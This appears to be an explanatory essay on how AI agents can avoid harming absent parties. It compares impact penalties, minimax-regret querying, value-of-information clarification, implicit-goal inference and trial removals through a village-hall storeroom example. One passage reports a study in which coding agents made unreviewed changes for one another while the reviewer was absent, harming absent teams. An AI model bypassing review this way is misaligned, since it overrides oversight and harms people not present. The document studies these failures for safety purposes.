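| Weight on the other agent | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
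| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a weight of 1/90 on the second agent's points is enough to justify returning it. The same arithmetic applies to the clinic. Suppose the agent loses 1 point by keeping the screens, and the clinic loses 90 if it needs them and they are gone. An agent that weighs both losses equally should then keep the screens whenever it sees more than a 1.1% chance that the clinic needs them.

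But somebody has to put the clinic on the list. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they have not addressed how to get a realistic list with probabilities, but they assume it could come from watching the environment, simulation or crowdsourcing. An agent could watch the storeroom for months without seeing a blood donor. A language model could suggest typical visitors to a village hall, probably including blood donors, but its probabilities would still be guesses.

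A longer list also brings in more conflicting interests. A list long enough to include the clinic may also include an artist who wants the broken chairs. In a third test, an agent's shortest route to the exit crosses another agent's garden. When the first agent gives a little weight to the gardener's interests, it walks round the garden. When it gives them ten times as much weight, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer route too. Using the worst score makes such conflicts harder to resolve, because a very unlikely entry can then decide what the agent does.

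### Asking about the right things

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, starts from a stricter rule, under which the agent needs the user's permission to change anything it isn't sure it may change. The agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about, then looks for the questions most worth asking the user.

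It can ignore anything that its best plan would never change, whatever the answers. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch quickly. It might cross a carpet, open a door or move either of two boxes, but a third box is never in the way, so it doesn't ask about that one. If it can ask about only a few features, it chooses the questions with the smallest maximum regret:

maximum regret of q = max [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

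Here *c* is the set of features that the user would allow the agent to change, and u(q, c) is the value of the agent's best permitted plan after asking *q*. The maximum is over every possible *c* and every other choice of questions *q′*. Suppose the storeroom agent can ask about only one item.

| The agent asks about | Floor it would free | Worst case | Floor it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screens | 6 m² | The committee would have allowed only the chairs to go | 4 m² |
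| The broken chairs | 4 m² | The committee would have allowed only the screens to go | 6 m² |
| The paint | 1 m² | The committee would have allowed only the screens to go | 6 m² |

The agent asks the committee whether it may change the screens, which is the question the clinic would want it to ask. The committee has never heard of the clinic, so it says yes. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user knows the right answer about every feature. An agent would be safer if it accepted "I don't know" and continued to treat changing the screens as forbidden.

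They tested the algorithm on 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets that the user might or might not want kept clean. It found the best questions every time, far faster than an exhaustive search. Its advantage over a simpler method was greatest when the robot could ask about only four of ten relevant carpets. They also let the agent change some things temporarily, such as opening a door, if it restores them by the end. Sometimes every available plan changes something that the agent doesn't know whether it may change. For that case, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, aims to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

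### When a question is worth its cost

Leaving every unknown alone means that the agent can do very little without asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, propose that an agent should ask only if

expected value of acting after the answer − cost of asking > value of acting now.

The REVOIR program uses a language model to list what the user might mean, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them.

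Suppose dumping the screens is worth 10 units if nobody needs them and −50 if the clinic does, and the agent sees a 10% chance that the clinic does. Dumping them now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. If the clinic needs the screens, there is a 60% chance that the caretaker knows, in which case the agent keeps them, for a value of 0. Asking the caretaker first leaves a 4% chance of dumping screens the clinic needs, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.04 × 50, or 7, before subtracting the burden of asking. The agent should therefore ask if that burden is less than 3 units. Asking a committee that knows nothing about the clinic is worth 4 minus the burden of asking, because no answer would change what the agent does.

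A good rule for when to ask can therefore also help an agent decide whom to ask. REVOIR doesn't help with that choice. It has one user and adopts that user's goals, so the −50 would count only if the committee cared about the clinic.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which each user has hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A program trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, even though it asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. A program that always asked also did worse than REVOIR. A language model simulated the users, and real people may be less consistent or less patient.

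Ordinary language models asked too few clarifying questions. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, GPT-5.4-mini asked for clarification less often when given more time to reason. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that none of its training methods, which used examples of what not to do, taught small agents to ask when a request could refer to more than one contact.

When users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions, because acting and then being corrected often took less effort than asking. This makes sense if the person who would object is in the conversation and the mistake can be undone. The clinic is not in the conversation, and nobody can undo a trip to the dump.

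### Goals that seem inevitable

People also leave out goals because they think the agent will achieve them whatever it does. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, give the example of a tourist who asks the way to an art museum. The tourist also wants to see the river and the city centre, but doesn't mention them because every route seems to pass both. The agent knows about the metro and sends the tourist that way, so the tourist sees neither.

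One method looks for bottlenecks, which are states that every route to the goal passes through. The agent considers various things the user might believe about the world, finds the bottlenecks under each, and treats them as things the user might want. It tries to include them all in its plan and asks the user only if it can't. In simulated worlds with 64 states, this reduced the average number of questions from 11.6 to 3.2 in three out of four kinds of world, and saved none in the fourth.

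Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about everything and one that asked a single well-chosen question. About 69% would rather buy the second. But the method assumes that users answer correctly, and only 68% of the participants' answers matched what the best plan required. Nearly everyone got a question about coffee beans wrong.

The storeroom key may be a bottleneck of this kind. The committee may assume that anyone clearing the room has to borrow it from the caretaker, who would notice the screens being carried out. An agent that gives a contractor its own key bypasses the caretaker, the one person likely to object. Asking who would normally see the screens being removed might therefore protect the clinic better than asking another question about the screens themselves.

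Coding agents can bypass people in a similar way. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave agents a shared set of files and a reviewer who was sometimes unavailable. The agents then made unreviewed changes for one another. On tasks designed with a trap, 43.7% of these changes harmed an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed.

### Letting people object before the change is final

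All these methods need someone to know about the unobserved party, or at least to imagine it. Software maintainers often can't know who uses their code, so they try to get those users to identify themselves.

A deprecation warning announces a change in advance, as a notice period does, but it appears at the moment of use. When an outside program calls an old function, the program's owner sees a message explaining that the function will be removed and what to use instead. A label on the screens saying "for disposal next April, call this number to object" would work the same way. The clinic's staff would see it when they picked up the screens, whereas only people with a key would see a notice on the storeroom door.

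A usage log doesn't depend on anyone reading a message. A company that runs an online service can count how often people use each feature before removing it. In the storeroom, a paper seal across the folded screens would show whether anyone uses them, because opening them would break it. But a record of use doesn't show what people rely on. Cloudflare could have counted every reply its service sent without learning that some devices needed the alias to come first. A seal wouldn't reveal that a retired actor just wants the old costumes to exist. And a software library that runs on other people's computers may send back no record at all.

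In a trial removal, the agent takes something away but keeps it so that it can be put back. Administrators sometimes switch off a server that seems unused and wipe it only if nobody complains. The storeroom agent could put the screens in the caretaker's garage and leave a note where they stood. The committee would get its floor space immediately instead of waiting out a notice period. The clinic would lose perhaps an hour on the day of its visit. Without the note, the clinic might cancel the session, and the agent would never hear about it.

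Saisubramanian and colleagues count a side effect as reversible even if someone other than the agent must undo it. By that standard, an agent can make many changes on a trial basis. They also warn that feedback may come late. A trial is useful only if it lasts long enough for the people who depend on something to notice that it's missing. Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the clinic needs the screens. It assumes that if the clinic does need them, it visits once a year, on a date the agent doesn't know, and has a 90% chance of complaining if the screens are missing.

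| Length of trial | Chance of a complaint if the clinic needs the screens | Agent's estimate after no complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7% | 9.3% |
| 90 days | 22% | 8.0% |
| 180 days | 44% | 5.8% |
| 365 days | 90% | 1.1% |

A month of silence after a notice is almost no evidence that nobody wants something kept, though a month may feel generous to the person giving notice. A year is a sensible minimum for a village hall because so many events are annual, but it would still miss a polling station that opens every five years.

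None of this helps animals or people who can't read a notice and object, such as a heron or someone who will live beside the river in 2100. For them, an agent has to avoid irreversible changes or give their interests some weight in advance.

### Which of these would have saved the screens?

| What the agent does | What happens to the screens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises lost options | It keeps them if the tables fit without throwing anything away, and otherwise may dump them first | Rubbish is as hard to remove as anything else |
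| Counts others' prospects | It keeps them if the list includes someone who needs privacy | Somebody has to write the list and guess the probabilities |
| Asks the committee | It dumps them with permission | A few minutes of the committee's time |
| Asks the caretaker | It keeps them if the caretaker knows about the clinic | A telephone call |
| Gives a month's notice | It dumps them ten months before the clinic's next visit | A month's delay |
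| Stores them for a year, with a note | The clinic probably gets them back | A year's storage |

Only storing the screens for a year protects the clinic even if nobody thought of the clinic beforehand. At £10 a month, a year's storage costs £120. If there is a 10% chance that the clinic needs the screens, and a 90% chance that it complains if it does, storage has a 9% chance of preventing the loss. It is therefore worth paying for if the loss would do more than about £1,300 of harm. Replacing a few folding screens might cost less than that, but cancelling a blood-donation session could easily do more harm. The agent should telephone the caretaker first because the call is so quick, but it still has a reason to store the screens if the caretaker has never heard of anyone using them.
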